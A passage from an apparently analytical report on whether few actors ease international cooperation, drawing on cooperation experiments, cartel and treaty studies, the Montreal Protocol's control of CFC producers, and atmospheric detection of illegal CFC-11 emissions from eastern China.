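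Harstad used this reasoning to explain why governments moved from the Kyoto Protocol, which bound 37 countries to emission cuts, to the Paris Agreement, in which nearly every country sets its own target. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) also found that broad, shallow agreements could leave everyone better off than narrow, deep ones.

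The advantage depends on having many countries to attract. If only four countries matter, a weight of two-thirds is enough to bring in all of them, and each gains 4. Lowering the weight to 0.1 attracts no more countries and reduces each country's gain to less than 1. For a technology with a handful of makers, a very shallow agreement would therefore give up depth without gaining members.

Like Schelling's whaling captains, a club also faces the risk that outsiders will expand as its members cut back, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a club makes 60 per cent of a harmful product and halves its output. If outsiders replace half of the lost supply, world output falls by 15 per cent instead of 30. With fossil fuels, outsiders can increase their use without building anything, because lower demand in the club makes fuel cheaper for everyone else. Leakage would stop if everyone joined the club,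 or if outsiders couldn't make the product. A club of a few dominant producers is therefore most promising where it is hard for newcomers to enter the market.

Clubs also have a legitimacy problem. Developing countries fear exclusion from decisions that affect them, and a country that had no say in a rule has less reason to accept it. Falkner preferred to attach the club to the universal treaty, so that the great powers could bargain separately but still answer to the wider group.

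Iverson (2024) proposed a compromise on depth with two tiers, in which the United States and the EU set a high carbon price and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. In Iverson's model, this achieved about a third of the efficient worldwide emissions cut, more than four times what countries would manage without coordination. However, it still depends on the United States and the EU being willing to impose the tariffs.

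### When the parties choose their own number

Barrett treats N as fixed before the bargaining starts, but the founders of a club choose its size. Snidal (1994), in *The Politics of Scope*, used this difference to explain why two groups of researchers disagreed about numbers. Scholars of international relations tended to treat the number of actors as part of the problem. Scholars of common-pool resources, such as shared fisheries and pastures, studied communities that made their own membership rules, and the successful ones either kept people out or made members contribute.

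The number of parties can be a result of cooperation as well as a cause. Suppose a fishery with fifty licensed boats stays healthy, while the one next to it, with two hundred boats, is ruined. The small number may have helped, but perhaps the first community was already organised enough to agree on licences and turn other boats away. Its ability to cooperate would then explain both the small fleet and the healthy stock. Success can also make a group larger. The postwar trade regime began with few members and grew as more countries wanted its benefits, so anyone who looked only at its later membership might conclude that large numbers make cooperation easier.

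Export controls can limit how many governments are able to make a dangerous technology, whereas inviting fewer governments to negotiate does not. If export controls keep new makers out for thirty years, the technology will seem to have been easy to govern because it had few makers, even though the controls were part of the reason it had so few.

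## Tests with laboratory games, price-fixing cartels and treaties

Laboratory games are the cleanest test of whether smaller groups cooperate better, because experimenters can assign people to groups of different sizes, so a group's size can't be a result of how well it cooperates. However, the games are very different from diplomacy, since most players are students earning modest sums for about an hour of their time. Price-fixing cartels and treaties involve real stakes, but their members choose whether to take part.

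### Repeated dilemmas with two to nine players

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, but all earn more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Adding players usually changes how much each can gain by defecting, so a fall in cooperation may come from the payoffs instead of the number of players. Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, avoided this problem by using the same payoffs for groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In the basic version, players earned 14 points each if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator earned 6. In other cases, earnings depended on the share of the other players who cooperated. In theory, cooperation therefore required no more patience in a group of nine than in a pair.

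Seventy-two people played 21 games each, and the experimenters reshuffled the groups every time. Each game ended at random, after a minute on average. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and they could see what share of their group was cooperating. Across three sets of payoffs, players cooperated 57 per cent of the time in pairs and 13 per cent in groups of nine, with a steady decline in between. In pairs and threes, the whole group cooperated for a substantial part of the time, but in groups of four or more it almost never did. Between the first seven games and the last seven, cooperation rates rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in threes, but larger groups did not improve.

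Martinez-Martinez and Normann attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, meaning that players don't know whether the others will try to cooperate. Suppose each player either always defects or follows the Grim strategy. If each of the others is 90 per cent likely to start by cooperating, the chance that all of them do is 90 per cent in a pair but only 43 per cent in a group of nine. In the basic game, trying to cooperate is worthwhile if there is at least a 0.17 per cent chance that everyone else will too. This threshold is so low because a betrayed player can switch within a fraction of a second, whereas successful cooperation brings gains for about a minute. To meet it, a player must think each of the others at least 0.2 per cent likely to cooperate in a pair, 12 per cent in a group of four and 45 per cent in a group of nine.

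This explanation predicts the direction of the fall but not its size. Even in a group of nine, a player who gave each of the others a 50 per cent chance of cooperating should have tried to cooperate. Groups of four seldom sustained cooperation although their threshold was only 12 per cent, so the players were either very pessimistic or not calculating in this way.

In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea in a game with separate rounds, where a group succeeded only if every member cooperated. When defecting brought an extra $9, experienced players cooperated in the first round 50 per cent of the time in pairs and 3.5 per cent in groups of four. When it brought $1, they cooperated 79 per cent of the time in groups of four and 36 per cent in groups of ten.

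By their calculation, a pair with $9 at stake and a group of four with $1 at stake were equally risky. In both, cooperating made sense for a player who thought each of the others at least 33 per cent likely to cooperate. After the first round, the two kinds of group cooperated at similar rates, 45 and 41 per cent. Reducing the temptation to defect roughly made up for doubling the number of players, as one would expect from the weak form of the claim about numbers. The number of players alone would not have been enough to forecast the outcome in groups of four.

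Boczoń and colleagues also changed the size of some groups halfway through. When players moved from groups of four to pairs, first-round cooperation rose from 18 to 60 per cent. When they moved from pairs to groups of four, it stayed high at first and then fell to 17 per cent over ten games. Cooperation may therefore decline gradually after a group grows, even if it initially stays high.

Another of their experiments suggests that the size of the k-group matters but is not all that matters. Groups of four that needed any two members to cooperate succeeded in 26 per cent of rounds, while groups of four that needed everyone never succeeded. Pairs, which also needed two cooperators, succeeded in 36 per cent of rounds. The spare members in the larger groups created a new problem, because each player could hope that two of the others would cooperate instead.

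### Markets with two, three and four sellers

Economists have run many similar experiments in which players act as firms. Each firm does better if all of them restrict output or keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) analysed 19 earlier studies of firms that choose how much to produce, and added new experiments. Pairs sometimes colluded, groups of three produced about as much as they would if each firm looked only to its own profit, and groups of four or more never colluded. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined the existing literature with two new experiments on 368 people, and found that collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four.

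Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, questioned whether the number of firms itself was responsible for differences in collusion. In the usual design, a firm's profit depends on its rivals' total output, so adding firms also changes the incentive to collude. With two firms, the gain from colluding was 0.89 times the extra profit from cheating on a collusive deal, but with four it was 0.64 times. Adding firms also changes the collusive output, which players may choose simply because it is a round number.

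They therefore made profit depend on the rivals' average output, which kept the ratio at 0.64 for two, three and four firms, and relabelled the choices so that no important one stood out. Under the usual design, four-firm markets produced 30 per cent more than the theoretical level for self-interested firms, and two-firm markets produced 2 per cent more. Under the adjusted design, markets of all three sizes were within 2 per cent of that level, and profits did not differ significantly. Pairs differed only in that their choices varied more. They made more collusive choices than larger groups, but their more competitive choices offset these in the average.

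This seems to contradict Martinez-Martinez and Normann, who also held payoffs constant and made them depend on the average behaviour of the others. The most likely explanation is that the pairs in Hanaki and Masiliūnas's adjusted markets hardly colluded, so cooperation could hardly fall further in larger groups. Their markets ran for a fixed 20 rounds, and in theory collusion then fails in the last round and therefore in every earlier one. Their players also chose among 17 levels of output instead of between cooperating and defecting.

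A second experiment by Martinez-Martinez and Normann supports this explanation. Players used a slider to set any degree of cooperation. They cooperated far less than with an all-or-nothing choice, even though the slider might have let groups build trust in small steps. With the basic payoffs, group size no longer made a significant difference. It also made no significant difference in the original experiment when a lone defector earned 22 points instead of 18. A small number of players seems to help most when the conditions already allow a small group to cooperate.

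Hanaki and Masiliūnas also point out that group size has a different effect when the outcome depends on the lowest choice anyone makes, as when the cheapest seller takes the whole market. Each extra player then makes it more likely that somebody will choose a low price. A weapon with which a single defector could cause a disaster resembles this game, whereas pollution is closer to the usual output experiments.

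Their finding concerns why numbers matter, and the number of producers can still help with forecasting. Outside the laboratory, a new producer usually changes everyone's incentives, and a count of producers also reflects that effect.

### Larger groups that contribute more

Public-goods experiments produce different results. Each player receives tokens and can keep them or put them into a group account. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, while a contributed token pays a fixed return to every member, including the contributor. If the return is 0.3, contributing a token costs the contributor 0.7 whatever the group's size, but the group as a whole receives 1.2 if it has four members and 30 if it has a hundred.

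*Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) compared groups of 4 to 100 people. *Cooperation in small groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) studied groups of 2 to 8. The table gives average contributions as a percentage of the tokens players received.

| Experiment | Return of 0.3 | Return of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac and colleagues | 18% in groups of 4, 26% in 10, 44% in 40, 40% in 100 | 43% in groups of 4, 44% in 10, 39% in 40, 38% in 100 |
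| Nosenzo and colleagues | 11% in groups of 4, 23% in 8 | 72% in pairs, 55% in 3, 65% in 4, 49% in 8 |

With the low return, larger groups contributed more in both experiments. With the high return, group size made no significant difference in the older experiment, but in the newer one, pairs contributed significantly more than groups of eight. Nosenzo and colleagues thought that people who care about others have more reason to contribute when each token benefits more people, but that larger groups find it harder to keep cooperation going. With the low return, there was less cooperation to lose. With the high return, groups of every size began by contributing between 71 and 77 per cent, and contributions then fell faster in the larger groups.

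*Group Size and the (In)efficiency of Pure Public Good Provision* (Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman, 2016) reports on the experiment run with 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100, in which larger groups again contributed more. Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found a positive but statistically weak effect of group size.

These results count against the idea that large groups always do worse, but the design favours large groups because every new member makes each contribution more valuable. By contrast, dividing a dangerous technology among more makers lowers each one's return on its own restraint, as with the country split in two. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, tested a falling return directly. Contributions fell significantly when groups grew from 4 to 10 and each member's return shrank, but not when the return stayed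 the same.

### Price-fixing cartels and the effect of talking

The members of a price-fixing cartel agree to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Like a treaty between states, their agreement has to be self-enforcing. *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies and Olczak, 2008) reports that prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very unequal size. The market experiments suggest that a group this large should fail to collude.

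Most of those experiments don't allow players to talk. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, compared markets without communication to markets where players could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round. Each firm named a price between 0 and 100, and the firm with the lowest price took all the customers.

| Firms | Average selling price without talking | With talking | Gain from talking |
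|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.1 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

Prices fell as the number of firms rose, gradually when the firms could talk and steeply when they could not. Eight firms that could talk kept prices slightly higher than two that could not. The effect of talking also lasted after the conversations ended. Groups of four that talked only in the first half of a session had an average price of 67 in the second half, compared with 6 for groups that had not yet talked.

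In the game run by Boczoń and colleagues, talking raised first-round cooperation in groups of four from almost nothing to 99 per cent, and cooperation stayed at 81 per cent in later rounds. They then cut the chance of another round from three-quarters to a half, which made cooperation barely worth sustaining even for players certain that everyone else would cooperate. With talking, cooperation was now only 30 per cent in the first round and 4 per cent afterwards. Players can learn each other's intentions by talking, but talking can't sustain an agreement that is not self-enforcing. Since governments can talk to each other, the sudden collapse of cooperation when silent groups reach four players probably exaggerates how hard it is for four states to cooperate.

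Communication also helps to explain why prosecuted cartels are so large. Firms that can keep prices high without meeting have little reason to risk a fine. If the expected fine cancelled out a price increase of 50, talking would not be worth the risk for the average pair in Fonseca and Normann's experiment, but it would be for the average group of four. Courts would then see more cartels of four than of two, even though pairs keep prices higher whether or not they talk. Court records also leave out undetected cartels. For both reasons, they can't refute the claim that small groups collude more easily.

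Inequality among cartel members raises a separate difficulty. In a 2008 experiment by Fonseca and Normann, which Davies and Olczak describe, prices were highest with two equal firms, followed by two unequal firms, three equal firms and three unequal firms. A firm with a small share gains less from a high price and more from undercutting it. Measured by capacity, the HHI was 0.50 for the two equal firms and 0.56 for the two unequal ones, so the more concentrated market colluded less. A very large member can't sustain the agreement alone here, because a price agreement is more like Schelling's catch limit than the lighthouse.

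Evidence on how long cartels last is mixed. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) studied 81 international cartels active after 1990 and found that the number of members had no significant effect on their stability. A simpler statistical analysis had found that cartels lasted longer in industries with a higher HHI, and that no other factor was significant. Levenstein and Suslow also found that cartels lasted longer if they had a scheme to compensate members who sold less than their agreed share. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, which fits Barrett's argument that punishment can do too much harm to the punishers. But these cartels may have retaliated because they were already failing.

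Even data on every cartel that ever formed would understate the effect of the number of firms. Twelve firms that form a cartel probably have some unusual advantage, such as a trade association that collects their sales figures, while three firms may be able to form one without such an advantage. Comparing how long the two cartels last therefore sets an exceptional large group against an ordinary small one.

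### Statistical studies of treaties

Researchers who compare treaties have found factors that seem to matter more than the number of parties. In *Environmental Regime Effectiveness*, Miles, Underdal and colleagues (2002) compared 14 environmental regimes and explained the results mainly by how sharply the parties' interests conflicted, how well the parties understood the problem, and how capable they were of solving it, which included how power was distributed among them. The number of parties was not one of the main explanations.

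*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) combined data from that project with a second database covering 23 regimes. It again found that the distribution of power mattered, along with decision rules, the depth of commitments and knowledge of the problem. It also examined the roles of "pushers", which want stronger rules, and "laggards", which resist them. This distinction limits what any measure of concentration can predict, because a field dominated by a pusher can have the same HHI as one dominated by a laggard.

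*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016) uses a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, security and human rights. The data cover what the agreements contain, such as procedures for settling disputes or leaving, and the problems their designers faced, so they can show how negotiators adapt a treaty to a large membership but not whether a large membership makes it fail. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of what treaties achieved and found consistent success only in trade and finance. In other fields, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties more effective.

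Selection makes estimates of the effect of the number of states hard to interpret, because these datasets contain only the agreements that governments managed to reach. Suppose 100 small groups and 100 large groups of states each face a problem, and half of the problems in each set are easy. Both sets sign treaties on all 50 easy problems, but on the hard ones, small groups sign 30 treaties and large groups only 5. If treaties succeed 80 per cent of the time on easy problems and 40 per cent on hard ones, the small groups have 52 successes from 80 treaties (65 per cent) and the large groups 42 from 55 (76 per cent). The large groups' treaties have the higher success rate, even though the small groups solved more problems.

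Treaty depth distorts the comparison in a similar way. Governments are more likely to join treaties that require little of them, and such treaties are easy to comply with. Large treaties may therefore look successful if researchers measure compliance but unsuccessful if they measure the effect on the problem, and researchers may then blame the number of members for a failure caused by weak rules. Statistical controls help only if researchers can measure how hard the problem was before negotiations began, and for that they usually have to rely on experts who already know the outcome.

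Most datasets also count signatories, but the claim is about the number of key actors. A treaty with 190 parties may depend on the five countries that make the product it regulates, and a treaty between two states may fail because a third can also make the product. Testing the claim on real agreements therefore requires checking, case by case, who could make the technology and whether they took part.

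## Control at the point of production: CFC manufacturers and the Montreal Protocol

The first case is CFCs, which researchers at General Motors discovered in the 1920s. Manufacturers liked them because they were cheap, non-toxic and did not burn. By the 1970s, CFCs cooled refrigerators and cars, propelled the contents of spray cans, expanded foam for insulation and cushions, and cleaned circuit boards. They are so stable that they drift intact up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them down and releases their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

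### Few makers and millions of users

McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, put the share of CFCs that escaped during production at under 2 per cent. Most of the rest escaped during use, testing or disposal. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, still chose to limit production because users were too scattered to monitor.

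Controlling production works because a chemical that is never made cannot be released, but it works slowly. The CFC-11 already held in equipment and foam would go on leaking even if every factory closed. At the end of 1981, that stock amounted to at least two years' output, according to the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982).

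Regulating CFC manufacturers was also much cheaper than regulating each use of the chemicals. *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Hammitt, 2009) reports US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates that controls on each use would have needed 32 officials and cost firms $300 million a year in paperwork, while tradable permits for producers and importers needed 4 officials and cost firms $2.4 million. The Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) cites other EPA figures with a smaller gap, $122 million a year for controls on each use and at most $23.6 million for permits. Some of the saving came from letting firms trade permits instead of having officials approve their technical plans, so the small number of manufacturers doesn't account for all of it.

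### Who made CFCs

According to Seidel, Ye and Andersen's *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*, 22 of the countries that later joined the Protocol had CFC plants in 1986. Thirteen of them were developed countries, whose plants made about 95 per cent of world output.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association's survey covered 19 companies that were still producing CFCs in 1981, many with foreign subsidiaries. It did not cover two Indian companies or the producers of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The surveyed companies made about 84 per cent of the estimated world output of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types. The world estimate is rough because the published Soviet figures ended in 1975, and later output was estimated by assuming growth of 18 per cent a year.

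The American company DuPont was by far the largest CFC manufacturer. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that it had more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. The EPA used 1986 figures to allocate rights to sell CFCs in the United States. According to Federal Trade Commission staff, DuPont held 46 per cent of these rights, Allied-Signal 24, Pennwalt 13, Kaiser 9 and Racon 4, and eight foreign suppliers shared the remaining 4 per cent.

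Ownership then became more concentrated. According to McDonald, Elf Aquitaine, which was 58 per cent owned by the French state, bought Racon through its subsidiary Atochem and bid for Pennwalt. eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances* lists only four later owners of the rights to make CFCs: DuPont with 50 per cent, Allied-Signal with 25, Elf Atochem with 16 and LaRoche with 9.

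| What is counted, on 1986 figures | Actors | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with rights to sell CFCs in the US | 13 | DuPont, 46% | 3.4 |
| Companies with rights to make CFCs in the US | 4 | DuPont, 50% | 2.9 |
| Governments, by output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 3 and a small remainder | European Community, 50% | 2.8 |

The last row uses McDonald's figures for the surveyed companies, which leave out the Soviet Union and China. The European Community made 372,000 of the 749,000 tonnes, the United States 238,000 and Japan about 73,000. The Community counts as one actor because the Protocol let its members meet their limits jointly.

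CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price, so companies made them near their customers, and a national market could have even fewer suppliers than the world market. The consultants Stevenson Kellogg Ernst & Whinney (1988) found that Canada had only two makers, subsidiaries of DuPont and Allied.

### How DuPont changed sides

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone. DuPont and other companies paid for research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

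DuPont's customers acted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans, and other consumer brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States banned nearly all aerosol uses in 1978, which left American makers with more factories than they needed. Maxwell and Briscoe report that CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. European governments rejected a ban, so their companies kept the aerosol market, and American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of world sales.

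DuPont resisted further controls. When the EPA proposed extending them in 1980, DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped the work in the early 1980s, when new scientific reports predicted less ozone loss. The substitutes it had found were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

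British scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists began a review. They concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce the ozone layer. One of them also expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. In September 1986, DuPont announced its support for international limits.

The commercial case had changed too. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs. Making the substitutes required advanced chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so few companies could compete. For example, a company that sells 100 units of an old chemical at a price of 1, with a profit margin of 5 per cent, earns 5. If a ban reduces its sales to 40 units of a substitute, at a price of 7 and a margin of 20 per cent, it earns 56. But if the company withdraws the old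 chemical without a ban, its customers will buy from a rival, so even a company with a quarter of the world's capacity needed governments to restrict every producer.

DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted a phase-out within ten. Both accepted the Protocol's 50 per cent cut. In March 1988, an international scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, and within a week DuPont's managers decided to stop making CFCs altogether. One of its vice-presidents argued that a competitor would announce a phase-out first if DuPont waited.

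### The European makers

ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany had less reason to want limits because they still sold CFCs for spray cans. They suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty to exploit it. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, the European industry accepted a cap only if it left room for some growth, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

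Complying with the treaty was cheaper for Europe than this resistance suggests. Aerosols accounted for 53 per cent of the European Community's consumption of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, and hydrocarbons could replace the CFCs in them. Europe could therefore halve its consumption of these two chemicals by changing only its aerosols. The United States had made that easy cut before 1986, the baseline year for the Protocol's reductions, so American users had to find harder ones.

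After 1987, the companies' strategies diverged. CFCs provided only 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's revenue and were attracting protests from Greenpeace. In 1989 Hoechst promised to stop making them by 1995, and it stopped a year early. DuPont and Atochem invested in both HCFCs, relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone, and HFCs, which do not damage ozone but do warm the climate. ICI concentrated on HFCs and urged the British government to support an early switch to them. Most European governments then pressed for faster limits on HCFCs than the United States wanted. Although there were few companies, their interests differed, and governments' positions partly followed those of their own producers.

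### What the treaty controlled

The Montreal Protocol required each party to freeze its CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them to 80 per cent of that level by July 1993 and 50 per cent by July 1998. The treaty weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 20 and exported 30 counted as having consumed 90. Its officials could work this out from the records of a few factories and the customs service, without visiting any users. Governments could also transfer production rights to one another, so that a multinational company could close its least efficient plants first.

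The Protocol took effect only when at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. This minimum-participation clause covered consumption as well as the number of countries, so small consumers could not have brought the treaty into force by themselves.

Trade measures put pressure on countries outside the Protocol. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties by 1990 and stop exporting to them by 1993. They also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of these from non-parties. A country that complied with the limits without joining could be exempt from these measures.

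The export ban relied on the concentration of CFC production. Countries without a CFC factory had to import CFCs, and most sellers were in countries that had joined the treaty. But India and China had their own factories and large home markets, so the ban threatened them much less, and neither had joined by late 1989. New factories could also be built elsewhere, because CFCs are fairly simple to make. Formosa Plastic, for example, planned to begin production in Taiwan in 1989.

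### Paying factories to close

The treaty gave developing countries with low CFC consumption per person ten extra years to comply. Partly because of this, production grew in those countries while factories in rich countries closed. The United States and the European Union ended production by 1996, with minor exceptions, so most of the remaining output was in developing countries.

A country's output at the time was a poor guide to whether it was a key actor. India made less than 0.2 per cent of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1981, but its production could grow enough to undo other countries' cuts. Developing countries argued that they had not caused the problem, since industrialised countries consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs.

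Seidel and colleagues report that the Fund approved $275 million to end CFC production in five developing countries by 2010. China's share, approved in 1999, was $150 million, and India's, approved a year later, was $82 million, together 84 per cent of the total. The Fund based its payments mainly on the profits that factories would lose by closing early, and recipients had some freedom in how they spent the money. China put $17 million into a plant that made HFC-134a, the main substitute for CFC-12 in refrigeration.

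Having few factories made it feasible to negotiate each country's closure, but it did not determine what the owners would do next. Some Indian factories could switch to HCFCs, which governments would later also restrict, so India's agreement ruled out further payments for closing those factories. In 2015 the parties were still arguing over whether the Fund should pay for such second conversions.

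Indian companies also had trouble entering the substitutes business. When they asked to license a process for making HFCs, the patent holders proposed a very high fee, a minority stake in a joint venture or a licence that restricted exports. DuPont's strategy was attractive because there were few suppliers, but this also made the transition harder for poorer countries.

### Profitable substitutes and gains from acting alone

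Perhaps the treaty succeeded because the main producers expected to profit from it, and their number was incidental. This explanation depends only on the profits DuPont expected when it made its decision, even though the actual profits after 1986 were smaller than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards altogether, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs. As more companies learned to make HFC-134a, its inflation-adjusted price fell to slightly more than twice what CFCs had cost.

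The expected profits from CFC substitutes depended on concentration. If hundreds of companies had been able to make the substitutes, competition would have removed most of those profits, and DuPont would have had much less reason to give up CFCs. Differences between companies are also needed to explain DuPont's position. It was ahead in research and had lost its aerosol sales, so it stood to gain more from limits than its European rivals did.

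Barrett's explanation is that each industrial country gained enough from protecting the ozone layer to justify acting alone. If the benefit was a hundred times the cost, a country needed only a little over 1 per cent of it to pass Olson's threshold. This is also roughly true for a country that closes only its own factories, because its costs and benefits fall by about the same proportion. When the threshold is this low, countries have little reason to free ride, and the number of countries matters little.

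Hammitt reports an EPA estimate that the benefit to the United States from fewer fatal skin cancers alone would far exceed the cost of compliance. The United States banned CFC aerosols before there was a treaty and later brought forward its phase-out to the end of 1995 without waiting for other countries. Germany and Canada also adopted national targets stricter than the treaty's.

Barrett's reading fits the years before 1987 less well. Britain and France had much the same reason as the United States to act alone, yet they resisted controls. They may have doubted the science, or given more weight to their producers than to public health. Haas (1992) argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials changed such views, above all by influencing the United States and DuPont.

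A country can also gain by acting alone, even if that doesn't solve the problem. The surveyed companies' output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from 813,000 tonnes in 1974 to under 600,000 in 1982, largely because of the decline in American aerosols. By 1987 it had risen back to 806,000, mainly because of growth in other countries and other uses. Barrett's argument explains why rich countries would want to stop and had little reason to leave the treaty, but protecting the ozone layer also required the rest of the world to stop.

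### What the small number of makers added

Concentration can't explain why the industry changed sides. DuPont made about half of American CFCs both in the mid-1970s, when it fought controls, and in 1986, when it began to support them. Methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, was harder to phase out although only two American companies made it.

Concentration made one company's decision matter far more. When DuPont announced in 1988 that it would phase out CFCs, its customers learned that they would lose their largest supplier, and other producers could no longer plausibly call a phase-out impossible. A company with 2 per cent of the market could have made the same announcement with little effect. Thirteen producers also pooled their tests of whether substitutes were toxic or harmed the environment, which would have been harder to organise among hundreds.

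The same concentration carried risks. The Federal Trade Commission's staff warned that large producers might hoard permits to keep CFC prices high. They might also be slow to develop substitutes, because these would make their permits less valuable.

Falkner's comparison of industries that used CFCs suggests that strong producers could slow the transition away from them. The electronics industry didn't depend on chemical companies for its technology, and consumption of its main CFC solvent fell from 277,000 tonnes in 1988 to 127,000 in 1992. Refrigeration companies worked closely with the chemical producers and waited for them to supply replacements. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Technical barriers were part of the reason, but Falkner thinks their close relationship with the producers also discouraged more radical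 designs.

Having few producers helped most clearly with enforcement. Even if every rich country wanted a ban and every large producer expected to profit from it, officials still had to stop the remaining sales, and they could do so by checking a few factories and the ports. These checks became less effective once the remaining legal production was far from the countries with the strictest limits. In 1994, Chemical and Engineering News reported that dealers in the United States were offering CFCs for less than the excise tax alone, which was $4.35 a pound. Control at the factory also works only if officials know where the factories are, and they no longer did when small plants in eastern China made CFC-11 illegally.

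## Inspecting many small producers: CFC-11 from eastern China

Developing countries had until 2010 to stop making CFC-11, fourteen years longer than rich ones. Governments had reported almost no production anywhere since 2006. Their reports didn't include illegal factories, and atmospheric measurements gave the first sign of them.

### Tracing the gas through the air

Two networks of stations measure CFC-11 at remote sites around the world, and scientists can work out global emissions from how fast the total falls. According to the *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021), by the Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel, CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years, so about 1.9 per cent of it breaks down each year. Between 2002 and 2012, the amount in the air fell by only 0.8 per cent a year, so new emissions, mostly from old foam and equipment, must have replaced the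 other 1.1 per cent. From 2014 to 2018, the decline slowed to 0.5 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing about 1.4 per cent, roughly a quarter more than before.

In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration estimated the increase in CFC-11 emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Neither faster leaks from old products nor changes in the atmosphere easily explained the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a source in the north, and the team thought at least some of the increase came from East Asia.

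Finding the region requires stations close enough to measure polluted air before it mixes with the rest of the atmosphere. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Readings jump when the wind brings air from a source. A computer model of the winds estimates where that air has been and how much emissions from each place would raise the reading.

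Suppose the model shows that every 1,000 tonnes a year from region A adds 2 units to the reading in a west wind, and every 1,000 tonnes a year from region B adds 1 unit in a north wind. If the station records 10 extra units in west winds and 1 in north winds, region A emits 5,000 tonnes a year and region B emits 1,000. The real calculation covers many regions and readings at once and finds the emissions that best fit the readings.

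Rigby and colleagues found that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, most of which came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They found no significant increase in any other region they could check, but few regions have suitable monitoring stations, and nobody has located the sources of the rest of the rise.

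By 2019, global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to their pre-2013 level. The Scientific Assessment Panel attributes about 60 per cent of the fall (plus or minus 30 percentage points) to eastern China. It expects the episode to delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone layer by six months to three years.

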